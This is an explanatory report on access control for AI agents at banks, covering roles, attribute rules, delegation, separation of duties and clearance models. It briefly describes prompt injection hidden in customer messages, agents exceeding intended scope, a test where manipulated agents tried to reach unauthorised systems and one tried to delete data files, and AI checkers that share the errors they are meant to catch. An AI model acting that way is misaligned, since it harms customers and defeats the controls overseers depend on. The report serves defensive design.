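# Tiered Access and Human Approval for AI Agents in Financial Firms

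## AI agents and access rules in a financial firm

Tiered access gives each person or program a level that sets what they may see and do, and whose approval their actions need. Banks have used it for their staff for decades. A branch cashier, for example, can look up a balance and pay out a modest sum, but a manager must approve a large transfer. Banks, brokers and insurers are now extending the practice to AI agents, which are systems built on a language model that plan steps and carry them out by calling software tools. A single agent can open thousands of customer files in a day and act on every one, so the firm has to decide in advance which files it may open and which of its actions need a person's approval.

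### How an agent acts

A language model on its own only produces text, so the software around it looks up accounts or moves money. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement for its Claude models as a contract. An application's developers specify which operations are available and the form of their inputs and outputs. To use an operation, the model produces a structured request, called a tool call. Software runs the operation and adds the result to the conversation. The model then produces either another request or a final answer.

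At a hypothetical bank, an AI agent handles disputed card payments. A customer writes that she never made an $84 payment at a petrol station.

1. The bank's software passes her message to the model, together with a list of tools: look up a payment, read recent payments on a card, propose a refund.
2. The model outputs a request to look up the $84 payment. The software runs the lookup and returns the time and place.
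3. The model outputs a request for recent payments on the card. The result includes a purchase in a shop 300 miles away, ten minutes earlier.
4. The model outputs a request to propose a refund of $84, with the two locations as the reason. The software places the proposal in a clerk's queue.

Real tasks can run much longer. The Financial Stability Board, in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), warns that an agent can take hundreds of intermediate steps towards a goal and make an error in any of them. (The Board coordinates the work of national financial authorities; its report is a consultation draft.)

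A firm can limit an AI agent by checking an action the model requests before software carries it out. If the model requests an $84,000 refund, no money moves until software runs that operation. Software outside the model can first apply a policy check, which allows or blocks the action. A written instruction to the model, such as "never refund more than $100", is weaker because it only changes what the model is likely to output. A policy check works whatever the model outputs, provided that the engineers wrote it correctly and every route to the payment system passes through it. Anthropic notes that its own servers run the operation for some tools, so a bank that wants to apply its own check would keep record lookups and refunds on its own machines.

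### Who may do what to which record

Access control is much older than AI agents, and its basic form is the same for a person and a program. A subject, such as a clerk, a manager or an agent, requests an operation on an object, and a rule allows or denies the request. The operation might be reading, changing or approving, and the object is a record or a system. For example, the rules might allow a clerk to read a customer's dispute file but not to raise that customer's credit limit. The system has to know who is making each request, which is one reason to give each agent its own identifier, as the Financial Stability Board suggests. The system should deny any request that no rule covers.

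A permission is a right to perform one operation on one kind of data or system, such as reading an account balance. Handing out permissions singly soon becomes unmanageable: 200 clerks who each need 30 permissions make 6,000 separate grants for someone to keep correct. Firms therefore bundle permissions into a role, a named set that goes with a job and that they can give to a person or an agent. The 30 permissions then appear once, under "disputes clerk", and 200 people hold the role. When one of them moves to the mortgage desk, an administrator takes away one role and gives another. (Formal models of roles add a good deal to this, including rules about which roles one person may not combine.)

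Least privilege is the rule that each person or agent gets only the permissions its task needs. The Financial Stability Board applies it to agents and to their sub-agents, which are the agents they pass parts of a task to. For example, the disputes agent needs to read card payments, but it does not need to read mortgage files or change a customer's postal address.

Giving a human clerk an unneeded permission often does little harm, because the clerk knows the job and has no reason to use it. Agents show this restraint less reliably. Greg Ruppert, an executive at FINRA, which oversees US broker-dealers, writes in *Emerging Trend in GenAI* that agents lack the tacit knowledge of human employees and may act beyond the scope the user intended. Unneeded permissions also increase the damage an outsider can do by hiding instructions in text the agent reads, such as a customer's message.

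### Seeing and deciding

A tier can limit data visibility, which is the records and fields a person or agent may read, and decision authority, which is the actions they may take, approve or stop. Either can exist without the other, so a single ranking in which senior people see more and decide more does not work for both. An internal auditor at the invented bank can read any dispute file from the first message to the refund, but cannot approve or change anything in it. A system administrator can switch the agent off, which stops every refund it has under way, but is not allowed to open any customer's file.

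Reading and acting can also cause different harms. If an agent reads a record it should not have read and discloses it to an outsider, the firm cannot undo the disclosure, whereas it can at least try to recover a mistaken refund. A bank might therefore reasonably let one agent pay out small sums while seeing very little of each customer's data, and let another read widely for research without being able to act. A single set of tiers, in which read access and authority to act rise together, cannot accommodate either agent.

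### What regulation adds

Any company might want limits like these, but a regulated financial firm also has duties as a condition of its permission to operate. It must supervise the people who act on its behalf, protect its customers' data, and keep records that let an examiner reconstruct a transaction. In many countries, it must also name the managers responsible for each part of the business.

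These rules still apply when software does the work. Jessica Rusu, chief data officer of Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), told Reuters that the FCA would apply two existing sets of rules to AI agents: the senior managers regime, which holds bosses responsible for wrongdoing, and the consumer duty, which puts customers' interests first (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the FCA reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers. FINRA's rules are neutral about technology, and Ruppert points out that they continue to apply in the same way. If the invented bank's agent refunds the wrong person, the bank has to answer for it and will want to know which agent made the request, what that agent had read, and who approved the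 payment.

Financial firms usually divide risk control among three groups, called the "three lines of defence". The first is the business unit that does the work, here the disputes desk, which owns the risks its work creates. The second is the risk and compliance staff, who are independent of the business unit, set limits and challenge its judgement. The third is internal audit, which examines whether the other two do their jobs.

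The Financial Stability Board expects business units to assess the results, controls and risks of each use of AI. Risk and compliance staff keep a view across the whole firm and may independently assess data quality or model performance. Auditors provide assurance in proportion to what is at stake. The Board calls it essential that the people who audit, test and manage risk stay separate from the teams that develop the system. Access rules call for a similar separation. The head of the disputes desk gains from faster refunds, so should not be the only person who decides how much the agent may pay out without human approval.

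### What firms use agents for, and how many use them

Ruppert lists six types of agent that US broker-dealers have begun to explore. The agents hold conversations, write software, work through fraud cases, watch for market abuse and money laundering, run internal workflows, and execute trades.

The Financial Stability Board describes an agent that a large international bank built to find new fraud patterns in real time and propose rules to catch them. The bank's fraud analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. The agent has contributed to three quarters of the bank's card fraud rules. Fraud losses fell by more than 20% in the first half of the 2026 financial year compared with the same period a year earlier, though it is unclear from this comparison how much of the fall the agent caused. The Board also describes an insurer whose AI system drafts a preliminary underwriting assessment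 from an emailed enquiry in about 45 seconds, a task that used to take staff one to three days. An underwriter still reviews the draft.

For adoption, the most useful figures are British, because they separate agents by how much they may do alone. The Bank of England and the FCA published them in October 2026, in the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80% had deployed agents, as DIGIT reports in *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). The categories overlap, since one firm can run several kinds:

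- 80% used agents to support human decisions.
- 46% had agents that execute actions within predefined rules.
- 22% had agents that need human approval for certain actions.
- 2% had agents that start and carry out actions with little human involvement at the time.

No more than 9% expected to let agents execute trades, initiate payments or approve outcomes for customers, even counting plans for the coming year. The large trading firms JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to a Financial Times report that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 summarised in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026).

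Other surveys report quite different adoption rates. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, in *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), found that 52% of the 352 financial firms it surveyed between October 2025 and January 2026 had adopted agents, including 29% that were still piloting them and 23% that were further along. Deloitte puts "at least moderate" adoption in the industry at 21%. The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit group, found in June 2026 that 62% of financial firms had deployed agents and that 93% of those firms gave the agents autonomy, according to Banking Dive.

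That 93% seems to contradict the British 2%, probably because "autonomy" means different things in the two surveys. An agent that issues routine letters under fixed rules could count as autonomous in one but fall well short of broad autonomy in the other. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise readers to treat adoption claims sceptically because the industry has no clear definition. The British and Cambridge figures are also self-reported, and the Cambridge researchers warn that firms keener on AI may have been more likely to respond.

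I would put most weight on the British breakdown, which fits the individual cases. Many firms use agents as assistants, but few let them move customers' money.

That may change soon. The FCA's *The Mills Review* describes firms as moving from systems that recommend actions to systems that take them. *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the regulator worries most about agents that start to initiate transactions, move money or arrange borrowing at speed and scale. Controls now lag behind policy. DIGIT reports that 94% of firms in the British survey had firmwide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring.

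### The disputed-payments agent

The invented bank is about to face that change. Its agent handles 1,000 disputed card payments a day and proposes a refund for each. Of these refunds, 700 are for up to $100, 250 are for between $100 and $5,000, and 50 are for more than $5,000. The 700 small refunds total at most $70,000, and the 50 large ones total more than $250,000. A person who read only the large cases would read one in twenty of all cases, and those would involve more than three times as much money as all the small ones combined.

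The agent works with people in four roles. Clerks work on the disputes desk, and a team supervisor runs it. A compliance officer belongs to the risk and compliance staff. A system administrator maintains the software, including the agent's permissions.

| Role | May see | May decide |
|---|---|---|
| AI agent | The disputed payment, the customer's message, recent payments on the same card | Nothing final; it proposes refunds |
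| Clerk | Dispute files in the clerk's own queue | Approve or reject refunds up to $5,000 |
| Team supervisor | All of the desk's dispute files | Approve or reject refunds of any size |
| Compliance officer | All dispute files, and the log of tool calls and approvals | Halt the agent; no power to approve refunds |
| System administrator | Settings and technical logs, without customer details | Change permissions and switch the agent off; no power to approve refunds |

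In this starting version, a person approves every refund, and 950 of the day's 1,000 proposals are small enough for a clerk to approve. Someone at the bank will eventually suggest issuing the 700 smallest without a clerk's approval. The last row of the table also allows abuse, because an administrator who can change permissions could take on the clerk's role, approve a refund to a friend, and then give the role back.

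## Roles, delegation and separation of duties

The system administrator's refund to a friend breaks no rule in the bank's table. Each row is reasonable by itself, but the table does not limit which rows one person may combine. Researchers developed rules for such combinations in the 1980s and 1990s with staff and ordinary programs in mind, and most of those rules also apply to AI agents. The main complication is that an agent often acts for someone else, so the bank must also decide whose rights the agent is using.

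### Roles as a formal model

Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996), in *Role-Based Access Control Models*, gave the definition of roles that most later work builds on. It starts from users (U), roles (R) and permissions (P), which two lists connect:

- User assignment is a set of pairs of a user and a role, written UA ⊆ U × R. One pair might be (Ana, clerk).
- Permission assignment is a set of pairs of a permission and a role, written PA ⊆ P × R. One pair might be (approve refunds up to $5,000, clerk).

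A user can have several roles, and a role can have many users and many permissions. The paper is mainly about human users but allows for autonomous agents such as robots, so an AI agent can also be a user.

Holding a role is different from using it. When a user logs in, she opens a session and activates some of her roles. The set roles(s) contains the roles active in session s, and it can include only roles that UA gives to that user. The permissions available in the session are those of all the active roles combined:

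permissions(s) = { p : (p, r) ∈ PA for some r in roles(s) }

Sessions help with least privilege. A team supervisor who spends the morning on small refunds can activate only the clerk role, and then a mistake that morning cannot release $50,000. The bank can also open a new session for each case its agent handles, so that the agent's access to a customer's payments ends when that customer's case closes.

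A role hierarchy lets a senior role inherit the permissions of a junior one. At the invented bank, the supervisor role sits above the clerk role and includes all its permissions. The compliance officer is neither above nor below the supervisor because each has a power the other lacks, which makes the hierarchy what mathematicians call a partial order. Inheritance can also create dangerous roles by accident. If someone defined a "head of operations" role above both the supervisor and the system administrator, its holder could approve any refund and change anyone's permissions.

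Constraints restrict what the lists may contain. A common one makes two roles mutually exclusive, so no user can hold both. Others cap the number of people in a role, or require a user to hold one role before taking on another. If the bank makes "system administrator" and "clerk" mutually exclusive, the administrator can no longer take on the clerk's role unless he can delete the constraint.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) helped to turn role-based access control into a standard. *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control* (Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues, 2001) sets out the draft, and the American standards body ANSI adopted the standard in 2004. The standard distinguishes constraints on the roles a user may hold from constraints on the roles a user may activate in one session.

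### Rules that depend on context

The clerk's row in the bank's table contains conditions as well as a role. "Up to $5,000" depends on the size of the refund, and "in the clerk's own queue" depends on the case. A model based only on roles can express such conditions only by creating a separate role for each combination. With five refund bands, four countries and two shifts, the bank would need 40 versions of "clerk".

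Attribute-based access control avoids this. NIST's *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control* (Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues, 2014) defines it as a method in which software decides each request based on attributes of the requester and the object, and on conditions such as the time. A single rule can then replace the 40 roles. It lets a clerk approve a refund if she is on shift, the case is in her queue, the amount is within her limit, and she did not propose the refund herself.

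The Financial Stability Board suggests attribute rules particularly for AI agents, because these rules can grant or withdraw permissions in real time as behaviour or circumstances change. For example, if the disputes agent opened 500 files in a minute, software could suspend its access until someone had investigated.

The flexibility of attribute rules makes auditing harder. Under a role model, an auditor can read a list of names to find out who can approve refunds. To find out who could approve one last Tuesday under attribute rules, the auditor needs to know who was on shift, whose queue held the case and what the limits were that day, so the bank has to keep all of those records. The attributes also need a trustworthy source. If refunds for duplicate charges skip a check and the agent decides which disputes get the label "duplicate charge", its own output determines what it may do. The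 label should come from a system that the agent cannot write to.

*Adding Attributes to Role-Based Access Control* (Kuhn, Coyne and Weil, 2010) describes a way to combine roles and attributes in which roles set the maximum permissions and attributes can only reduce them. This suits agents well because a compliance officer can see the most an agent could ever do in a short list, while the amount, time and case narrow the permissions for each request.

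### Whose rights an agent uses

An agent can have its own identity, with an account and roles like any other user, or it can act by delegation, with rights that come from the person who instructed it.

*Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* (Daya, Dunlap and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that gives each agent an entry in the same directory as the staff and a role with the fewest permissions its work needs. The platform has no shared or anonymous agent accounts, so every logged action can be traced to one identity. All six authors work for Zafin, which makes software for banks.

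If a clerk delegates work to an agent by letting it use her login, the log shows only the clerk, and nobody can tell later which files she opened herself. A better method is to give the agent a token, a digital pass that names both the clerk and the agent and that other systems can verify. Jones, Nadalin and colleagues (2020) define such tokens in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an internet standard.

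When customers use AI agents, banks find it difficult to tell what the customer has authorised from what a rogue agent is doing. Daly (2026) reports in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI* that JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Citigroup, Wells Fargo and Morgan Stanley have restricted or completely blocked third-party agents. Andrew Shikiar, head of the FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, wants agents to carry a signed credential showing who authorised them, for which actions and within what limits. A bank needs the same information about its own agents whenever they act for someone.

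It is not safe to rely only on an agent's own identity or only on the rights of the clerk using it. An agent that serves the whole disputes desk needs an identity that can open every clerk's cases, so a clerk could use it to reach cases she shouldn't have access to. If the agent instead acts with the clerk's rights, it can do everything her job allows, including approving refunds, which is more access than it should have.

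### The intersection rule

Combining the limits solves both problems. Let A be the permissions of the agent's own role, U those of the user it acts for, and T those that the current task needs. A safe scheme has to meet three requirements:

1. The agent must not do anything the bank has not cleared it to do, so its effective permissions must lie within A.
2. The user must not gain anything through the agent that she may not do herself, so they must lie within U.
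3. Least privilege allows only what the task needs, so they must lie within T.

The largest set that meets all three requirements is the intersection, which contains the permissions that A, U and T have in common:

effective permissions = A ∩ U ∩ T

Suppose that a clerk asks the agent to investigate the $84 petrol station payment in her queue, and that both clerks and the agent may propose refunds.

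| Permission | Agent (A) | Clerk (U) | Task (T) | Effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read the $84 dispute | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read recent payments on the same card | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Propose a refund of $84 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Read another dispute in the clerk's queue | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Read a dispute in a colleague's queue | Yes | No | No | No |
| Approve a refund of $84 | No | Yes | No | No |

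The clerk's power to approve refunds and the agent's access to other queues do not transfer between them.

The contents of T must come from something the agent cannot influence while it works, or a misled agent could widen its own task. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) recommends that software provide only the tool needed for the current step. An agent gets the calculator while it adds up a cost, and the email tool only when it reaches the step that sends the result. In the paper's design, a model writes the whole plan before the agent reads any outside text. Instructions hidden in a customer's message then cannot add a step, although they can still corrupt the information that one step passes to the next. The bank's disputes are so alike that it could use a simpler method, a fixed list of three tools for every case.

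### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes what can happen without such a rule. A company let its customers run a compiler, a program that translates code into a form a computer can execute. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. It also let each customer name a file for debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, and it overwrote the billing records.

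The disputes agent could fail in the same way. Suppose a clerk wants to know where her former husband has been spending money. His dispute is in a colleague's queue, so she cannot open it herself. She asks the agent to compare her current case with his. The agent's role covers every queue, so it reads his file and gives her a summary of his payments. The log shows only that the agent read a file its role allows. Under the intersection rule, the software refuses the request, however she words it, because the file is outside the clerk's permissions.

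Hardy's story also shows why the rule has to apply to each request rather than to the agent as a whole. The compiler had a good reason to write statistics that its customers could not touch. The disputes agent also has to add entries to an audit log that no clerk may edit, which it could not do if the software limited every request to the clerk's rights. Each request therefore needs a label showing whether the agent is acting for the clerk or for the bank. Software outside the model should attach the label, since a misled agent could choose the wrong one.

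The intersection does not prevent a bad action that all three sets permit, such as a proposal to refund a customer who is lying. It also applies only when the agent makes a request, so an agent that keeps one clerk's case in memory can reveal the details while working for another clerk, without opening a file. The bank can prevent this by clearing the agent's memory between sessions.

### Jobs without a user, and sub-agents

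Sometimes an agent acts without an instruction from an employee. PYMNTS's *Banks Put AI Agents Through Performance Reviews* (2026) gives the example of a fund manager in Hong Kong who emails the US bank BNY at 2 a.m. New York time about a transfer that has not settled. An agent can read the email, pull the records and draft a reply, which a human manager reviews before it is sent. Until that review, there is no employee involved whose permissions could serve as U.

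Suppose the disputes agent runs an overnight job, with no user present, that matches shops' replies to open cases. If the software treats a missing user as having unlimited rights, the rule reduces to A ∩ T, and the job loses a safeguard while no one is supervising it. If it gives a missing user no rights, the job cannot run. Reusing the rights of the last clerk who logged in would be worse still, because that clerk may have moved to the mortgage desk that afternoon.

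A better solution is to replace U with a mandate (M), a list of permissions that a named person approves for the job in advance and that expires unless she renews it. The mandate should include only permissions she has herself. A clerk could therefore approve a job on her own queue, but a job across the whole desk would need the team supervisor's approval. Here the mandate would cover reading open disputes and attaching shops' replies, but not proposing refunds. When a customer's message starts the work, the agent should read only payments on that customer's cards, whatever she asks for.

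When an agent delegates to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should get only the permissions E ∩ A′ ∩ T′, where E is the set of actions the delegating agent may currently take, A′ is the set the sub-agent's role allows, and T′ is the set allowed for its part of the task. Each further delegation can remove permissions but not add them, so even the last sub-agent in a long chain can do nothing on the clerk's behalf that the clerk could not do herself.

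The chain of delegation breaks when a sub-agent logs in with its own account. For example, the disputes agent might send a shop's 30-page reply to a document-reading agent that the whole bank shares. If that agent uses its own broad account, it can also open mortgage files, and the clerk again has a confused deputy, now one step further away. Under the internet standard for tokens, a token can list every earlier party in the chain, but systems are to consider only the original user and the agent now acting when they decide whether to allow a request. The server that issues each new token therefore has to narrow the permissions.

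### Separation of duties

The intersection rule applies to each request separately, but a fraud can consist of several requests that are each allowed. Clark and Wilson (1987), in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, argued that military computer security focused on secrecy, while businesses mostly needed to prevent fraud and error. They based their model on two bookkeeping practices much older than computers. Staff may change important records only through approved procedures that keep the books consistent, and no single person may carry out every step of a transaction.

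When a firm buys goods, for example, one employee authorises the order, a second records the delivery, a third records the invoice, and a fourth authorises the payment. An employee who could do all of this alone could pay a friend for goods that never existed. When the work is divided, the fraud requires someone else to record a delivery that did not happen. The protection fails if the employees collude, so Clark and Wilson suggest choosing at random who performs each step, which makes collusion harder to arrange.

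Under their model, the system also treats outside information, such as text that someone types in, as unreliable until an approved procedure has either turned it into a valid record or rejected it. This covers a customer's message and also an agent's refund proposal, which is partly based on that message. Another rule bars anyone who can certify a procedure from running it, so the engineer who signs off the refund software cannot use it to issue refunds.

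Banks apply separation of duties to payments through dual approval, in which one person enters a payment and another releases it. Static separation of duties forbids anyone to hold both roles, while the dynamic form lets a person hold both but limits when she may use them. In the NIST standard, the dynamic constraint stops her from activating both roles in the same session, but she could still enter a payment in the morning, log out, and release it herself in the afternoon. Dual approval therefore needs a stricter dynamic rule that stops anyone from releasing a payment they entered.

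The static form is easier to audit, because an auditor can confirm from the list of role holders alone that nobody has both roles. The dynamic form suits small teams. If a team of four has two people who enter payments and two who release them, payments stop when both releasers are away. If all four have both roles, any two present can keep working.

### Who instructs, who approves and who changes the rules

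The Financial Stability Board's draft lists dual authorisation for transactions above a certain value among the controls for agents that handle money. An agent makes it easy for one person to pass such a check alone. Suppose a clerk tells the disputes agent to propose a $4,000 refund to her cousin, and then approves it. The system pays the refund because the proposer and the approver have different identifiers, even though the clerk made both decisions.

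The check has to trace the agent's work back to the person whose instruction started it, and bar that person from approving the result. This is a small burden at the invented bank, because most cases start with a customer's message, so any clerk who has the case in her queue can approve the refund. When a clerk starts a case herself, a colleague has to approve the refund.

People can also influence an agent without instructing it on a particular case. Someone who edits its standing instructions could add that customers of a certain shop always deserve a refund, and wait for friends to file disputes. The people who write those instructions, choose the model or connect the tools should therefore not approve refunds. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors and security specialists, told Daly that auditors have usually tested individual steps, such as whether a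 payment matches its authorisation. With agents, they must also test the agent's authority across the whole sequence, including unexpected paths. He recommends that firms reassess their controls after a model update, a new tool connection, a changed prompt or a broader mandate.

The tiers themselves also need protection. The team supervisor gains from a higher refund limit for the agent, and the system administrator has the technical means to set one. The bank could require the supervisor to request a change, the compliance officer to approve it and the administrator to enter it, with software that rejects any change the compliance officer has not approved. The same procedure should cover changes to people's roles. Otherwise, the administrator could give the clerk's role to an accomplice, even if he were banned from holding both roles himself.

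No agent should be able to widen its own permissions, even indirectly. A coding agent that can edit the file containing the refund limits can do this, whatever its role is called. But one person should be able to restrict an agent or switch it off without a second signature. If the disputes agent starts paying the wrong people, waiting for that signature adds to the losses.

### A second agent as checker

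Dual approval is slow when both parties are people, so banks will be tempted to use a second agent as the checker. Del Rosario and colleagues include an optional checking agent in their design. It inspects the plan before anything runs, and it uses a different model, prompt or persona from the planner so that it is less likely to repeat the planner's mistakes. They recommend this design but do not test how well it works.

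The benefit of the checker depends on whether the two agents fail on the same cases. Suppose 20 of the disputes agent's 1,000 daily proposals are wrong, and the checker misses 10% of wrong proposals in general. If the two agents' errors are unrelated, 2 bad refunds get through each day. But the cases that mislead the first agent may also mislead the checker. If the checker misses half of the 20, 10 bad refunds get through. A trial with randomly planted errors could still show a miss rate of 10%, so the bank should test the checker on mistakes its own agent has made.

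*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied the errors of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random on questions with four options, the figure would be about 33%. Models from the same company had more similar errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

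*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Struber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve. When one model graded the answers of others, it favoured models that resembled it. Neither study measured how often a checker misses a bad refund, and both used models older than those that banks can buy now. Even so, their findings make it unsafe to assume that a checker is independent just because it comes from another supplier.

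A checker that reads the first agent's reasoning could also repeat its mistake, if it accepts an argument that the records do not support. The bank can reduce this risk by giving the checker only the original records and starting a new session for every case. This does not protect against instructions hidden in a customer's message that both agents have to read.

Two people can also make the same mistake, but separation of duties relies partly on deterrence. A clerk who helps a colleague steal risks dismissal and prosecution, and an agent faces neither. On this evidence, a second agent is useful as an extra filter that can block a refund or send it to a person, but its approval should not replace a person's. Ordinary software is a better automatic checker wherever the bank can define the test exactly. A program that compares each refund with the payment in the ledger will catch $840 entered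 instead of $84 every time, and nothing in a customer's message can change its result.

### Agents as employees

Banks first devised accounts, roles, managers and second signatures as controls for staff. Some firms now also describe their agents as a kind of employee. BNY had more than 100 "digital employees" by October 2025, with logins, email addresses, human managers and performance reviews, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"* (2025). Each can be a bundle of several agents. Robin Vince, the bank's chief executive, said that with a login and an email address, such a bundle "can essentially operate as a human would inside the environment".

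NASCUS's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* (2026) reports that the number of digital employees had grown to 134 by early 2026, alongside 48,100 human staff. According to Microsoft's *The making of a Frontier Firm*, each digital employee has an employee number in the corporate directory and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output.

BNY gives its AI "digital employees" less freedom than the name suggests. One type validates payment instructions, and the bank confines each copy to a narrowly defined team to limit the information it can access, according to Finextra's *BNY to give AI-powered 'digital employees' their own emails*. Another type finds weaknesses in the bank's systems and writes code to fix them, but then asks a human manager for approval, according to PYMNTS's *Banks Adopting AI Agents After Seeing Benefits of AI Chatbots*.

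PYMNTS reports that BNY's open payment investigations have fallen by nearly 80%. The drop is impressive if the agents caused it, but it does not show that logins and performance reviews made them safer. Some of the enthusiasm comes from interested parties. Microsoft sells AI products to businesses, and Vince sits on OpenAI's board, as Axios' *AI in the C-suite* (2026) notes.

Daya and colleagues also model the agents on Zafin's platform "much like human employees", with the same security controls and regular performance evaluation. People review the incoming work, the agent's plan and its result. If something is ambiguous partway through, the agent asks a question and stops work until a person answers.

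Their case study covers 49 changes to two of Zafin's own software products. The developers and their supervisors estimated that the platform saved 38% of the time the work would otherwise have taken on one product, and 76% on the other. The authors call the results descriptive because no comparison group did the same work without the platform. The study shows that a firm can run agents this way, but it offers little evidence that a firm should, because the agents wrote software and did not handle customers' accounts, and the study did not compare employee-style controls with any alternative.

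For a few months, the idea of treating agents as employees had some official support. The Financial Stability Board's draft of June 2026 listed steps that firms take to oversee agents, as part of a voluntary menu of practices. One was to adapt human resources controls "in a way that treats them as synthetic employees". The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large banks and other financial firms, objected in July. GFMA (2026) wanted firms to focus on accountability, traceability and oversight in proportion to risk, without framing agents as employees.

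The final version, published on 15 October, dropped the line, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). The Board now tells firms to recognise that agents "do not reason like humans" and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways.

The best argument for the employee model is practical, because a bank already has a directory of its employees and their managers, regular reviews of who still needs which permissions, and a procedure for closing accounts when people leave. An agent in that system has an owner, and somebody will notice when its job ends. Without this oversight, it may keep a working password long after everyone has forgotten why it has one.

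The best argument against applying staff controls to AI agents is that many of these controls depend on the employee being a person. References, training and discipline work because people have a past, learn on the job and do not want to lose it. A clerk who receives a strange instruction will often ask a colleague before acting on it, but an agent may not. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) describes a case study from the Board's final report in which a large life insurer found during testing that people could manipulate agents into trying to enter unauthorised systems. One agent tried to delete data files.

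Unlike an employee's login, an agent's login can also cover a thousand copies working at once, and a model update can change how all of them behave overnight without any change to the directory entry. A manager who thinks of an agent as a dependable junior colleague may therefore check its work too little.

Much of this dispute is about the word "employee". GFMA accepts that some controls on agents may resemble those on staff, and BNY's narrow teams suggest that it does not trust its digital employees the way it trusts people. A bank can manage agents through its staff directory, access reviews and offboarding process without assuming that they have a clerk's judgement.

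The hypothetical bank would give the disputes agent its own directory entry and a named manager who does not approve refunds. It would not give the agent a copy of the clerk's role, which allows approvals of up to $5,000 because the bank trusts its clerks' judgment. Whenever the bank changed the underlying model, the agent would have to qualify for its permissions again, like a new clerk.

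## Data visibility for agents and their supervisors

The disputes agent now has its own identity and a short list of permissions, but the bank still has to decide what the agent may read and who may read what it writes. An ordinary refund program outputs an amount and an account number, which reveal little, but an agent outputs free text that can include anything it has read. FINRA's *GenAI* warns that agents may unintentionally disclose or misuse sensitive information, and suggests that firms consider how to monitor agents' access to systems and handling of data.

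### System, record, field and purpose

A bank can set data visibility at four levels:

- System: the agent may query card payments but not mortgages.
- Record: it may open the $84 petrol station dispute but not the next one in the queue.
- Field: within that dispute it may read the shop, time and amount, but not the customer's full card number.
- Purpose: an investigator may read a customer's payments to look for money laundering, but not to help the sales team offer her a loan.

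Software cannot observe a person's intentions, so it has to enforce purpose indirectly. It can require an open case number, for instance, and release only the records linked to that case. (This is the task's share of the intersection rule.)

*Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) recommends separate checks on the customer, the business area and the fields, all of them outside the model. The permission check has to narrow the list of matching customers before the agent shows it to the user. Suppose a clerk asks about "Mr Khan's dispute" and the bank has three customers of that name with open disputes. If the agent lists all three and asks which one she means, she learns about two disputes she may not be authorised to know about, before anyone has opened a file.

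### Clearance levels

The oldest formal answer to the question of who may read what comes from work on military secrets. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, set out a mathematical model of it, and Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives a compact version. Every subject and object has a label, written λ, which consists of a level and a set of categories. One label dominates another (≥) if its level is at least as high and its categories include all of the other's. There are two rules:

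- Subject s may read object o only if λ(s) ≥ λ(o).
- Subject s may write to object o only if λ(s) ≤ λ(o).

"Only if" means that ordinary permissions still apply. Suppose the bank's levels are public, internal, confidential and restricted, and the agent's label is (confidential, {cards}). This label allows the agent to read an internal manual for the card desk. The agent cannot read a confidential mortgage file because its label lacks the mortgage category, and it cannot read a restricted fraud file about cards because its level is too low.

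The write rule stops a program from copying a confidential file into a public one. Sandhu gives the example of a text editor that works properly but also secretly copies the user's files for the person who wrote it. The organisation trusts people with a clearance not to put secrets in a public document, so the rule applies only to programs, which may contain hidden instructions. It should apply to agents for the same reason, since an agent can pick up such instructions from a customer's message.

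If the write rule were applied strictly, an agent on a disputes desk that had read confidential notes could never write to a customer, who has no clearance. The rule also lets a program damage records it cannot read by writing to files above its level, so some versions allow writing only at the program's own level. Neither rule covers covert channels, which are indirect signals such as a program's memory use or running time.

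### The Chinese wall

Ordered levels do not suit a bank that advises competing companies. Suppose the invented bank also advises corporate clients, including two rival supermarket chains, Alder and Birch, and an airline, Crane. Alder's takeover plan is no more secret than Birch's, so a level that lets someone read one would also let them read the other, which is the danger.

Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), formalised the barrier that financial firms use against this. All the records about one company form a dataset, and the datasets of competing companies form a conflict-of-interest class. What a person may read depends on what she has already read:

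- Read rule: she may read a record only if, for every record she has read before, the new one either belongs to the same company or lies in a different conflict class. Her first read is always allowed.
- Write rule: she may write to a record only if the read rule gives her access to it and she has read no unsanitised record about a different company. (A sanitised record is one that disguises which company it describes.)

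An analyst who starts with a clean slate might make these requests:

| Request | Already read | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read Alder's takeover plan | Nothing | Allow | First read |
| Read Crane's debt figures | Alder | Allow | Airlines are a different class |
| Read Birch's accounts | Alder, Crane | Refuse | Birch competes with Alder |
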